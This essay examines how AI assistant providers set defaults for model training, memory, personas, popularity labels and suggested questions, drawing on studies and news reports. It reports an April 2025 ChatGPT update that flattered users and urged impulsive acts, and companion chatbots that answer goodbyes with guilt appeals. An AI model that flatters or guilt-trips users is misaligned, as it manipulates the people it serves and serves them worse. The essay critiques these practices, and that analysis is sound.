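Anthropic gave two main reasons for wanting the data. Chats would help its systems detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. These reasons are plausible, but they explain only why the company wanted more chats, not why the setting should be on by default. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic referred the reporters to its announcement, according to an excerpt in OODA Loop's *Anthropic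 users face a new choice*.

The Decoder calls the pop-up a dark pattern and argues that it breaks European rules, under which a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. Users gave permission by pressing "Accept" without touching the switch. Those who kept pressing "Not now" had agreed to nothing when the deadline came, and they then had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude. The article is therefore not quite right that anyone who failed to opt out by the deadline would be allowing training.

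Companies usually justify a default by saying that it spares people a decision, but Anthropic already required every user to stop and answer before continuing, which makes the preset harder to defend. If the switch had started in neither position, each user would have needed one more tap.

Anthropic did some things better than its competitors. It gave people about six weeks' notice, put the switch on the same screen as the terms and let them change their minds later. OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default for years, but it escaped this kind of scrutiny because it never had to announce a reversal. Many Claude users, however, had signed up when Anthropic promised not to train on their chats without permission. Anyone who remembered that promise had good reason to assume that a routine-looking update left it in place.

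### What people know and what they change

None of these companies publishes the share of its users who turn off memory or training. Anthropic could probably produce the most informative figures, because it has used both defaults. It must know how many people opted in before August 2025 and how many left the switch on afterwards. The difference would still overstate the effect of the default, because the earlier option was in a settings menu, while everyone had to respond to the later one.

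Research on what users know about memory is also scarce. The closest study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examines what people did rather than what they understood. Dash and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, who used their right under EU data protection law to get copies of their data and donated them to the research. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 65 had saved memories. They had 2,050 in total, or about 32 each.

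To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". They found such a request in 84 messages (4%). ChatGPT had started the other 96% of memories without a detected instruction. Only 25 participants had ever asked it to save, change or forget anything.

A keyword search can miss requests such as "From now on, call me Sam", which contains none of the keywords. It may also have missed requests written in other languages, since six in ten participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it caught, ChatGPT would still have initiated about 80% of the memories.

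The 96% figure means that ChatGPT, not the user, selected nearly everything on the list. It doesn't mean that users objected. OpenAI designed the feature so that they wouldn't have to ask, and many who like it would see no reason to. In the terms used for nudges, a person who can delete any entry has kept their freedom of choice but exercised little agency over what the record contains.

Some of that record was quite personal. Dash and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the memories and found that 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it. Under a separate set of labels, 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. About 7% of the memories fell into the law's specially protected categories, and 35% of participants had at least one memory about their health. These figures are approximate. Two researchers who labeled a sample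 of 100 memories agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The health entries suggest that this training often fails, although the researchers did not report how many of those entries users had requested. The researchers traced 84% of the memories directly to what the user had said, so most were faithful to the conversation.

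Claude doesn't save information about health, race, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user turns on an additional setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which some people would rather not explain every time they ask for recipes. The first time Claude declines to save such information, a notice offers to turn the setting on, so the user can decide with a real example in front of them. Gemini's approach is the least protective, because Google warns that with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize answers. Anthropic's safeguard depends on how well Claude recognizes sensitive topics, and the ChatGPT results are a reason to test this.

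Users may also misjudge where a memory will turn up. Claude now shares one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, when Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and Claude's memory already includes how she likes updates written. Cowork could also draw on a complaint about her that the user made in a chat. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, citing The Register, reports that no setting separates the two tools' memories while memory is on.

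Even people who understand the memory settings can lose access to them. In *Restore "Reference Chat History" Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user wanted ChatGPT to keep saved memories without drawing on old chats, but says the switch for this had disappeared from their phone, computer and web settings. The user says OpenAI's support team replied that the option was still available, then didn't answer after receiving screenshots. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's help page confirms that memory controls vary with the user's plan, region and version of the feature.

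### Leaving with a memory, or leaving it behind

Memory makes an assistant more useful the longer someone uses it, which also makes it harder to leave. After a year, ChatGPT may have stored a person's job, the names of their children and how they like their emails written. If that person tries Gemini for an afternoon, its answers may seem worse only because it lacks this information. Trying a rival is therefore a less reliable test of quality than it was for search engines, where Allcott and colleagues found that two weeks with Bing changed many people's minds. When memory is on by default, this disadvantage for rivals grows without the user ever deciding to commit to one assistant.

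Providers have begun to offer ways around the problem, usually to attract each other's customers. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to move to Gemini. Users copy a suggested prompt into their old assistant, which summarizes their preferences, and then paste the summary into Gemini. This takes a few minutes but transfers only what the old assistant includes. Users can also upload their full chat history as a compressed file. Claude also has import and export tools, which Anthropic describes as experimental.

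Moving a chat history to another assistant can undo a user's earlier refusal to have it used for training. Suppose someone turned off ChatGPT's training switch on the first day and later imports three years of conversations into Gemini. Google saves the imported chats in the user's activity and may use them to train its models, just like chats that took place in Gemini. To prevent this, the user has to notice Google's default during the import, when their attention is on getting the new assistant to work.

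Stored chats can also end up with a company the user never chose. If a service where people talk with invented characters went bankrupt and had to sell its assets, the buyer could get users' conversations along with the software, unless the law or the service's own terms prevented it.

Some users may tell a company's AI characters things they wouldn't tell a friend, with only that company in mind. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors will want the best price for whatever it owns, and a large collection of intimate conversations might be part of what the buyer is paying for. A company can't sell chats it has already deleted, so the retention default affects what can be sold, though few people would think of this at sign-up.

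### Separate reasons for separate defaults

The case for having memory on from the start is that the user who provides the information also benefits from it. Someone who mentions a nut allergy once can get safer recipes without repeating it every time. Thaler and Sunstein's argument for helpful defaults could justify this if most users would choose memory when asked and the rest can easily turn it off. The argument is weaker for model training, because training on a person's chats does little for that person.

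Turning training on by default can reasonably be defended. If sharing chats burdens each person very little and everyone gains from better models, people might all prefer that most of them share, even though each has little reason to opt in. Organ donation has a similar structure. But providers don't apply this reasoning to customers who can bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic leave business customers' chats out of training by default, although those customers also benefit from better models. Companies have trade secrets to protect and legal duties to meet, but consumers also share sensitive information about their health, marriages and employers.

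Memory benefits the provider as well as the user. It gives people a reason to stay, and on personal ChatGPT accounts with training on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models. Someone who accepts memory to get better recipes may also be supplying training data in a more condensed form. Anthropic turns memory off by default for its Team and Enterprise customers, which suggests that it doesn't consider the feature harmless in every setting.

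A choice about memory is also easier to reverse than a choice about training. Users who regret having memory on can delete the entries, if they can find them all, and the assistant will stop using them, but users who regret allowing training can only limit future use of their data. This is a reason to accept memory being on by default, at least with sensitive topics excluded, but to ask users to choose explicitly about training. A provider that believes most people would gladly contribute their data could present the choice with neither option preselected and publish the share who agree.

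## The persona an assistant starts with

Users can find switches for memory and model training, but no single switch controls an assistant's persona, because the provider builds it in several layers and puts only some of them in the settings.

### From base model to menu

A base model has learned from a huge number of documents to continue text, and it can do so in almost any voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes ChatGPT by first training a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including correctness, safety and users' approval. An assistant tends to become more agreeable as the company gives users'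 approval more weight.

The provider then adds a system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The user normally doesn't see it. The system prompt for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's styles, included an instruction to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

A spoken assistant also needs a voice, which involves more than sound. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT's voice mode that used one system prompt for professional behaviour and another for emotional engagement. The prompts changed both what ChatGPT said and its intonation.

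ChatGPT's menu of preset styles is under Personalization, where "Base style and tone" offers Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Changing the style affects every chat, including existing ones. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which users can set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

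OpenAI describes the Default style as "clear and neutral", but its own examples of the style are chattier. In the example about whether ants farm fungi, the Default answer begins, "Yep—some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers." The Efficient answer begins with "Yes" and the name of the ants' tribe.

Companion apps, which offer a character to talk to, let users change more. Replika users can alter their companion's personality, but Joshi and colleagues report that this requires rewards, which users can earn by logging in every day. On Character.AI, users can type a public figure's name and have the software fill in the profile, photo and voice. Joshi and colleagues describe the default characters at Kindroid and xAI as glamorized and hypersexualized.

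### Goblins in the default

A ChatGPT user can change the style, the voice and their own standing instructions, but not the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) clearly illustrates this difference. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. "Goblin" was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

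OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to the training for the Nerdy style. The reward signal for nerdy answers also tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never offered the style, still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

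People who had never opened the menu were therefore getting traces of a style that others had picked, and they couldn't remove those traces by choosing Default. Goblins are harmless, but flattery could spread in the same way.

Making an assistant warmer may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models made more mistakes and told users more of what they wanted to hear, even though the instructions for making answers warmer called for keeping every factual detail unchanged. OpenAI says that choosing a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do. That may be true of personalities chosen from a menu, but it is less safe to assume about warmth that a company trains into the default.

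### What a warm persona does to the people who get it

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field experiment. It randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, to either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. Both personas used the same underlying model. Users with the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges with the assistant, spent 10.6% more time with it and came back for 8.1% more sessions. They also had it create 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so some of the extra conversation produced output.

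The effect depended on why people came. Among those whose first message set a task, the persona made no significant difference in the first session. With the warm persona, those who opened with small talk or a personal matter had 16.0% more exchanges but no significant increase in files. The gap widened in later sessions, when this group returned 49.4% more often with the warm persona, compared with 12.2% for people who came with a task. One of the researchers works for Singapore Sapiens Technology, which appears to be the platform's maker, though the findings are not entirely flattering to the company. Li and colleagues note that extra conversation uses computing power whether or not it produces anything.

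More use can be good or bad for the user. Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues looked at this over a month, with 2,028 UK adults who talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the persona from inside the model. They found a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added it at a chosen strength λ, so that an internal state h became

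h + λv.

At λ = +1 the model joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as released. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and participants can't easily override it through conversation.

On scales from 0 to 100, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. The gap in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because people grew tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful (the difference was 0.2 points, well within chance).

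Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Participants with a relationship-seeking model were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and, after the month, 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. A comparison group of 1,506 people who talked to the assistant only once showed no such effect on future plans. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person comes to like the assistant less while minding separation more.

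None of this made people measurably better or worse off. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A month is short, and an average over the general population could hide harm to a few vulnerable people. The trial also compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, so it overstates the effect of making a company's usual persona a little warmer or cooler. But attachment peaked at a moderate strength, around λ = 0.5, and Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 not far below that, at 0.28.

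The results of the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, are harder to interpret. They assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for at least five minutes a day. In their March 2025 paper, they report that both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. The largest of these coefficients was −0.11, for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The advantage disappeared among heavy users.

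Those estimates hold daily use constant, but the assigned version affected daily use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Comparing people with equal use could therefore match unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and the randomization no longer guarantees that they are alike. In a revised abstract, the researchers report that they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Heavy use could make people lonely, or lonely people could use it heavily.

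Flattery has clearer effects over a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment in which people chatted live with an assistant about a conflict with someone else. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. People may therefore prefer the version that serves them worse, at least if repairing the conflict would have been good for them.

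Other personality traits seem to matter less for trust. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbots that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. A chatbot's personality had a medium effect on how competent it seemed, small effects on how risky and well-meaning it seemed, and no significant effect on trust (p = .06).

People may not notice a chatbot's tone much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on whether people check a chatbot's answers, only seven of about 200 participants mentioned its warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of those seven saw it as a negative.

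### How many people would keep it

Every one of these trials assigned the persona. They measure what it does to someone who gets it, which is a separate matter from how many people would keep it if they had a choice. The effect of presetting a persona depends on both. Let d be the default effect for a choice between a warm and a neutral persona. Let e be the average effect of the warm persona on the people whose persona depends on the preset. Changing the preset from neutral to warm then changes the average outcome across all users by

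d × e.

If a warm persona raises exchanges by 24.2%, as at Agnes AI, and 80% of users would keep whichever persona came first, a warm default would raise total exchanges by about 19%. If the share were 27%, the average gap in Jachimowicz and colleagues' studies of yes-or-no defaults, the rise would be about 6.5%. This calculation assumes that people who leave settings alone respond to warmth as everyone else does. They might not, since people who can't stand chatty software are more likely to change the persona.

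No company has published d for a persona. The closest figure is that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses. If the six other alternatives to Default had each been as popular as Nerdy, the seven together would have produced 17.5% of responses, leaving more than 80% to Default. This is a guess, because Friendly could be far more popular than Nerdy, and people who change settings probably send more messages than people who don't. But it is consistent with how few ChatGPT users opened the old model menu to get a reasoning model.

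People readily use persona controls that are put in front of them. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy and subservience. Participants wanted different personalities for talking through stress, a nightmare and a problem at work, and they valued the control. They were paid to try it, but the result still makes it hard to conclude that people who rarely use a persona menu in the settings are content with one persona for everything.

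### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. Its responses flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring the old version on Monday. Sam Altman called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", Fortune reported.

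OpenAI said it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery then, and it released the update based on the users' response.

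The users' approval was real, but it applied to individual answers or a brief trial. A compliment on a business plan is pleasant the first time, and it takes several days to notice that the assistant compliments every plan. Kirk and colleagues found a similar decline in appeal over a month. The people who liked the update and the people who complained about it may also have been different people, and OpenAI's account doesn't rule this out. Either way, a company can't infer from thumbs-up ratings that people would choose the resulting persona if they knew how it behaved.

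No one agreed to the change either. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and users had no setting to keep the previous version. Susser and colleagues' reasoning about hidden influence applies well here. Someone whose plan ChatGPT had just praised would probably guess that the plan was good, not that the company had adjusted a reward signal that week. OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, so the episode falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but users still guessed wrong about why ChatGPT was praising them.

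OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. It later promised to announce even subtle changes. Offering a choice only partly solves the problem, since most users would presumably stay on the default.

### The return of GPT-4o

Less than four months later, people protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o. According to TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality*, many users missed GPT-4o's more agreeable manner, especially those who had relied on ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but only for paying customers.

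OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that later models had better personalities and more ways to adjust them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder manner. Joshi and colleagues quote one user who called the retirement "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

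The 0.1% is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say which users it counted, and those on free accounts could not choose the model. If one user in twenty were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Paying users also had to select an old model that OpenAI had already tried to withdraw. Even so, the figure suggests that the people who protested were a small minority, though 0.1% of several hundred million is several hundred thousand people.

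Most of them had probably never chosen GPT-4o, because it had been ChatGPT's default. Their attachment was sincere, but it doesn't show that the preset had matched what they wanted. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month in every group, including those with the cold models. Users' loyalty therefore doesn't prove that a company picked the right persona, since almost any persona might have produced it.

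People who are attached to a persona deserve some care when the provider changes the default. In August, users lost a familiar persona with no period in which both the old and new ones were available. In January, they got 15 days' notice. Free users who missed GPT-4o also had to subscribe to get it back. This came close to charging people to keep something they already had, a dark pattern that Joshi and colleagues described in 2026 as not yet observed in chatbots, although nothing suggests that OpenAI planned it.

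OpenAI says it used the protesters' feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025 and removed from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who had switched to it for its personality had about four months with it. A style such as Friendly can remain available after a model is retired, but training also shapes the persona, so the style won't be quite the same on the next model.

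### Whether simulated emotion should be opt-in

Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies make roleplay and simulated emotion opt-in. They also want an option, "possibly set as the default", that removes the chatbot's social and emotional layers. Their report is not entirely consistent about this, because in its detailed recommendations they ask only for clear disclosure and an easy way to opt out. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, would allow companies to design for attachment only when it serves a specific goal of the user's.

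In one of their examples, a woman used Claude for everyday tasks. She had not asked for a romance, but it wrote her an essay with an acknowledgement to "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love, and a relationship followed. Companion apps can be more deliberate. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which companion chatbots answered 37% of attempted goodbyes by appealing to guilt or the fear of missing out, and such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

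An assistant with its social layers removed still has a persona, and its formality and brevity affect people too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that disclaimers reminding people that the assistant is a machine made chatbots less likeable and lowered trust in their competence, though claims about having a relationship with the user also lowered both.

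Many people also want warmth, and answering a request for comfort with a numbered list does not give them more autonomy. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Joshi and colleagues accept that some users welcome these features.

The argument that some default is unavoidable works better for tone than for simulated emotion. Every answer must have some tone, but no answer has to claim that the assistant watched a film last night or will be hurt if the user leaves. Such claims are false or at least unsupported, and a provider can leave them out while keeping the assistant kind. Users who want them can opt in by asking for a story or a character. Downloading a companion app is arguably a request for roleplay too, but hardly a request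 to be made to feel guilty about leaving at bedtime.

Tone still needs a default, and it isn't obvious when to ask users to replace it. Users asked on the first day would judge by first impressions, which favour the warm persona more than later experience does, while users asked after a month would be used to whichever persona the company gave them. A provider could instead give each new user two styles, a few days apart and in random order, and then ask which to keep. This would resemble the trial of Bing after which many Google users changed their minds, and it would also provide the missing figure for d.

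## Popularity claims, "recommended" labels and suggested questions

A designer can label a preselected option to make people more likely to keep it. A warm persona, for instance, could be labeled "most popular" or "recommended". Popularity claims are a form of social proof, the use of information about what other people choose to influence someone's decision. Suggested questions, like the four above the keyboard in the composite sign-up, come later and influence what a person asks.

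### What a few words add to a preset

A popularity claim can inform people. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar voices may reasonably think that the one most users picked is at least tolerable. The claim can also pressure people who dislike being the odd one out, even if popularity has nothing to do with quality.

A "recommended" label implies that someone who knows the product compared the options and found this one best for the user. It usually doesn't identify who made the recommendation or whose interests they had in mind. People already tend to read a default as advice, so the label should most affect those who don't. Designers can also recommend an option without using the word. Joshi and colleagues show a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. Its "Keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to leave is small text reading "This was helpful".

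Labels and presets mostly affect different people. In the simple model of passive users, a share s keeps the preset without considering it, so a label doesn't affect them. If the label raises an option's share among everyone else by Δq, the option's share among all users rises by (1 − s)Δq. With 60% of users passive, a label that raises the share among the others by 10 percentage points raises the overall share by only 4. On an active-choice screen, where everyone has to pick something, the same label could raise the overall share by the full 10. A company could therefore replace a preset with an active choice and still steer people through the label.

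Suggested questions save typing and show people what an assistant can do. They also set the topic, because choosing a suggested question takes less effort than thinking of a new one.

### Examples from AI products

The companion app Replika tells people that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", according to the May 2026 report by Joshi and colleagues. Smaller text on the same screen gives the number who have joined as 10 million. The report's entry on social proof gives no example from the sign-up screens of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In its example from plan selection, ChatGPT applies a different kind of pressure by counting down the messages a user has left with a better model and suggesting an upgrade.

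Stores for customized assistants use both popularity claims and recommendations. In January 2024, OpenAI opened its GPT Store for GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users and companies had built. The store had a leaderboard of popular GPTs and a selection that OpenAI featured. Character.AI displayed how much people had used each character. The BBC reported in January 2024 that its Psychologist character, made by a psychology student, had received 78 million messages.

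### Eight versions of the same music chart

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested what happens when people can see what is popular. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

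Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

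Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the songs appeared in one column sorted by downloads instead of a randomly arranged grid. Popularity now determined a song's position as well as the number beside it, so some of the increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top. A store that ranks assistants by use also combines position with visible counts. Even if the counts are accurate, they partly reflect which assistants happened to get users early, because people can see the counts when they choose.

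### Social proof in shops and sign-ups

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) used software to examine about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping websites and found social-proof messages on 275 sites, or 2.5%. Nearly all were "activity" messages about what other shoppers had viewed, bought or put in their baskets. Of the 313 activity messages, 29 were deceptive, and these appeared on 20 sites. Some sites used a random number generator to produce the number of people "currently viewing" an item. The resale site thredUP invented buyers' names and locations for a fixed list of products that it always showed as just sold.

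The real number of deceptive messages may be higher, because the researchers could check only those created in the visitor's browser, not those created on the shops' servers. Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 outside suppliers of such messages, whose software was on 1,066 of the shopping sites. One supplier, Boost, had a page called "Fake it till you make it" that explained how to create fake orders.

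These figures measure how common the messages were, not whether they worked. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested several techniques by offering Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. With a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% signed up. A "mild" version, which offered a preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", raised sign-ups to 25.8%. An "aggressive" version, which also put people who tried to decline through further screens, raised them to 41.9%.

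The mild version combined a default, a label and an extra step for refusing, so we can't attribute the gain of 14.5 percentage points to the word "recommended". Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately in a second experiment and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Social proof worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act at once didn't increase sign-ups. A popularity claim on a sign-up screen therefore probably matters less than a hard-to-find "no" button or a missing fact about the price. But they also found that the aggressive version angered people while the mild one did not, so a company that uses mild techniques may hear few complaints.

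### Useful, irrelevant and unverifiable claims

Whether a true popularity claim is useful depends on the decision. An app that finds friends through a user's contacts can tell the user which of them have joined. This helps someone decide whether to use group chats, which are worth more when friends are there. The same information beside a training switch would give the user no reason to leave the switch on.

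The 78 million messages to Character.AI's Psychologist show that many people found the character engaging, which is useful to know for someone who wants entertainment. They don't show whether its advice was sound. A distressed person could easily take the number as a sign of competence, so it can mislead even though it is accurate.

Replika's claim that millions of people have met a soulmate is unverifiable. "Millions" means at least two million, which would be at least one in five of the 10 million people who joined. Replika can count how many users chose a romantic companion, but not how many found a soulmate. A new user can't check the claim either, so the number isn't useful to them. Joshi and colleagues classify the claim as "fake" social proof, but "unverifiable" is more accurate because they don't show that it is false.

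### How a preset becomes "most popular"

A popularity figure can also be true and still reflect little more than the company's preset. Suppose a company gives 1,000 new users a warm persona by default, and 600 of them keep whatever is preset. The other 400 choose for themselves: 120 pick the warm persona and 280 pick a neutral one. The company can truthfully announce that 72% of its users have the warm persona and label it "most popular", although 70% of the people who made a choice rejected it. If the company had preset the neutral persona instead, 88% of the same users would have had that one.

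The label then starts to influence the people who choose. Suppose the share of them picking the warm persona is now 30% plus a fifth of the total the company advertises. Advertising 72% raises their share to 44.4% and the total to 77.8%. Advertising 77.8% raises the total to 78.2%, and if the company keeps updating the label, the total settles at about 78.3%.

In this example, the loop adds only about six percentage points to the total, far less than the preset did. But it raises the warm persona's share among active choosers from 30% to about 46%. A company that counted only active choosers to correct for its preset would therefore still get an inflated figure. It would need to ask people who had seen neither the preset nor the label, like the independent listeners in the music experiment.

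Popularity can also influence software that chooses on a person's behalf. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) adapts the music experiment to AI agents choosing scientific papers. Giving randomly selected papers a head start shifted later agents' choices towards them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) audits eight language models as shoppers, using claims that range from "A popular choice" to a "#1 best-selling model" with over 100,000 customers. The audit also uses a control sentence about a printed identification code, to separate the effect of popularity from that of any extra sentence. If an assistant picks apps or products for its user, a popularity count could affect the choice without the user seeing the count.

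### What suggested questions change

Many people open an assistant without knowing what to ask. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of users of one very large assistant leave without starting a conversation. The researchers work at ByteDance, which makes the Chinese assistant Doubao. Their system, IceBreaker, uses summaries of a person's past chats to select interests the person seems likely to return to, then writes a few questions about those interests. Its training favours varied lists that lead to more sessions and contain questions people are likely to click.

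In a live test that ran for more than a month, people clicked IceBreaker's questions about 9.4% more often than the product's existing suggestions. The share of users who started a conversation rose by only about 0.13%, and the number of days they used the product by 0.18%. These are relative increases, so a share of 80% would rise to about 80.1%.

Together, those results suggest that IceBreaker mainly changed what people asked. If one user in ten had clicked a suggestion before, a 9.4% increase would mean about nine more clickers per thousand users, but only about one more person per thousand started a conversation. Most of the extra clickers would therefore have started one anyway. This inference would fail if clicks had been much rarer than one in ten.

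Zheng and colleagues illustrate how the topics shift with one user, whose past chats were about planning a weekend, translating a Latin article on philosophy, running a language model locally and, in several cases, anime. IceBreaker filtered out the translation as noise. Three of its four suggestions were about anime or dressing up as anime characters, and the fourth was about speeding up language models. Across users, the suggestions covered a wider range of topics than the old ones, but leaned more towards psychology, anime and entertainment than the interests IceBreaker had started from. Though a user may enjoy all of them, over a year suggestions chosen for clicks could narrow what someone uses an assistant for.

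Suggestions continue after the first message. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes "conversation-leading" suggestions as increasingly central to ChatGPT, Claude and Doubao. These suggestions aim to guide a conversation in a more useful or engaging direction. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude often end answers with a follow-up question or, more recently, a teaser such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".

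The order of suggestions seems to matter, at least for people who use them. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) studied 96 users of an assistant that the researchers ran on WhatsApp. Users could ask for six follow-up questions, but only two appeared at first, and seeing the rest took another tap. Of the questions people selected, 89% were among those two, compared with a third if they had picked at random. The researchers did not vary the order, so the first two may also have been better questions. When follow-ups were available, users chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time.

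WaLLM also offered a list called "Top-rated Questions", although a language model, not users, decided which questions were relevant enough to include. The name shows how easily a designer can suggest popularity without any votes. Among the 17 people who used the assistant for just one session, this list accounted for 62% of the actions they took through buttons and menus. That is only about 18 actions, so it is weak evidence that newcomers depend on such lists.

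People can feel more in control when an assistant makes suggestions. In a small experiment reported in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), one group used an assistant that started the conversation and offered options, while another group of 14 had to start it themselves. The group given options rated their sense of agency at an average of 5.43, compared with 4.07 for the other group. One participant said the options "showed me what kinds of things I could ask for". This helps someone facing an empty text box, but the ratings don't show how far the options influenced what people went on to explore.

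Interviews in *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study of a system that helps people examine proposed AI laws, suggest that people can feel independent while following the assistant's agenda. One participant picked a suggested question about what would happen to chatbot data after 60 days under a privacy bill, and thought it was a good point. Another said the AI "wasn't pushing me one way or the other". A third would want to choose questions more deliberately if the decision were real.

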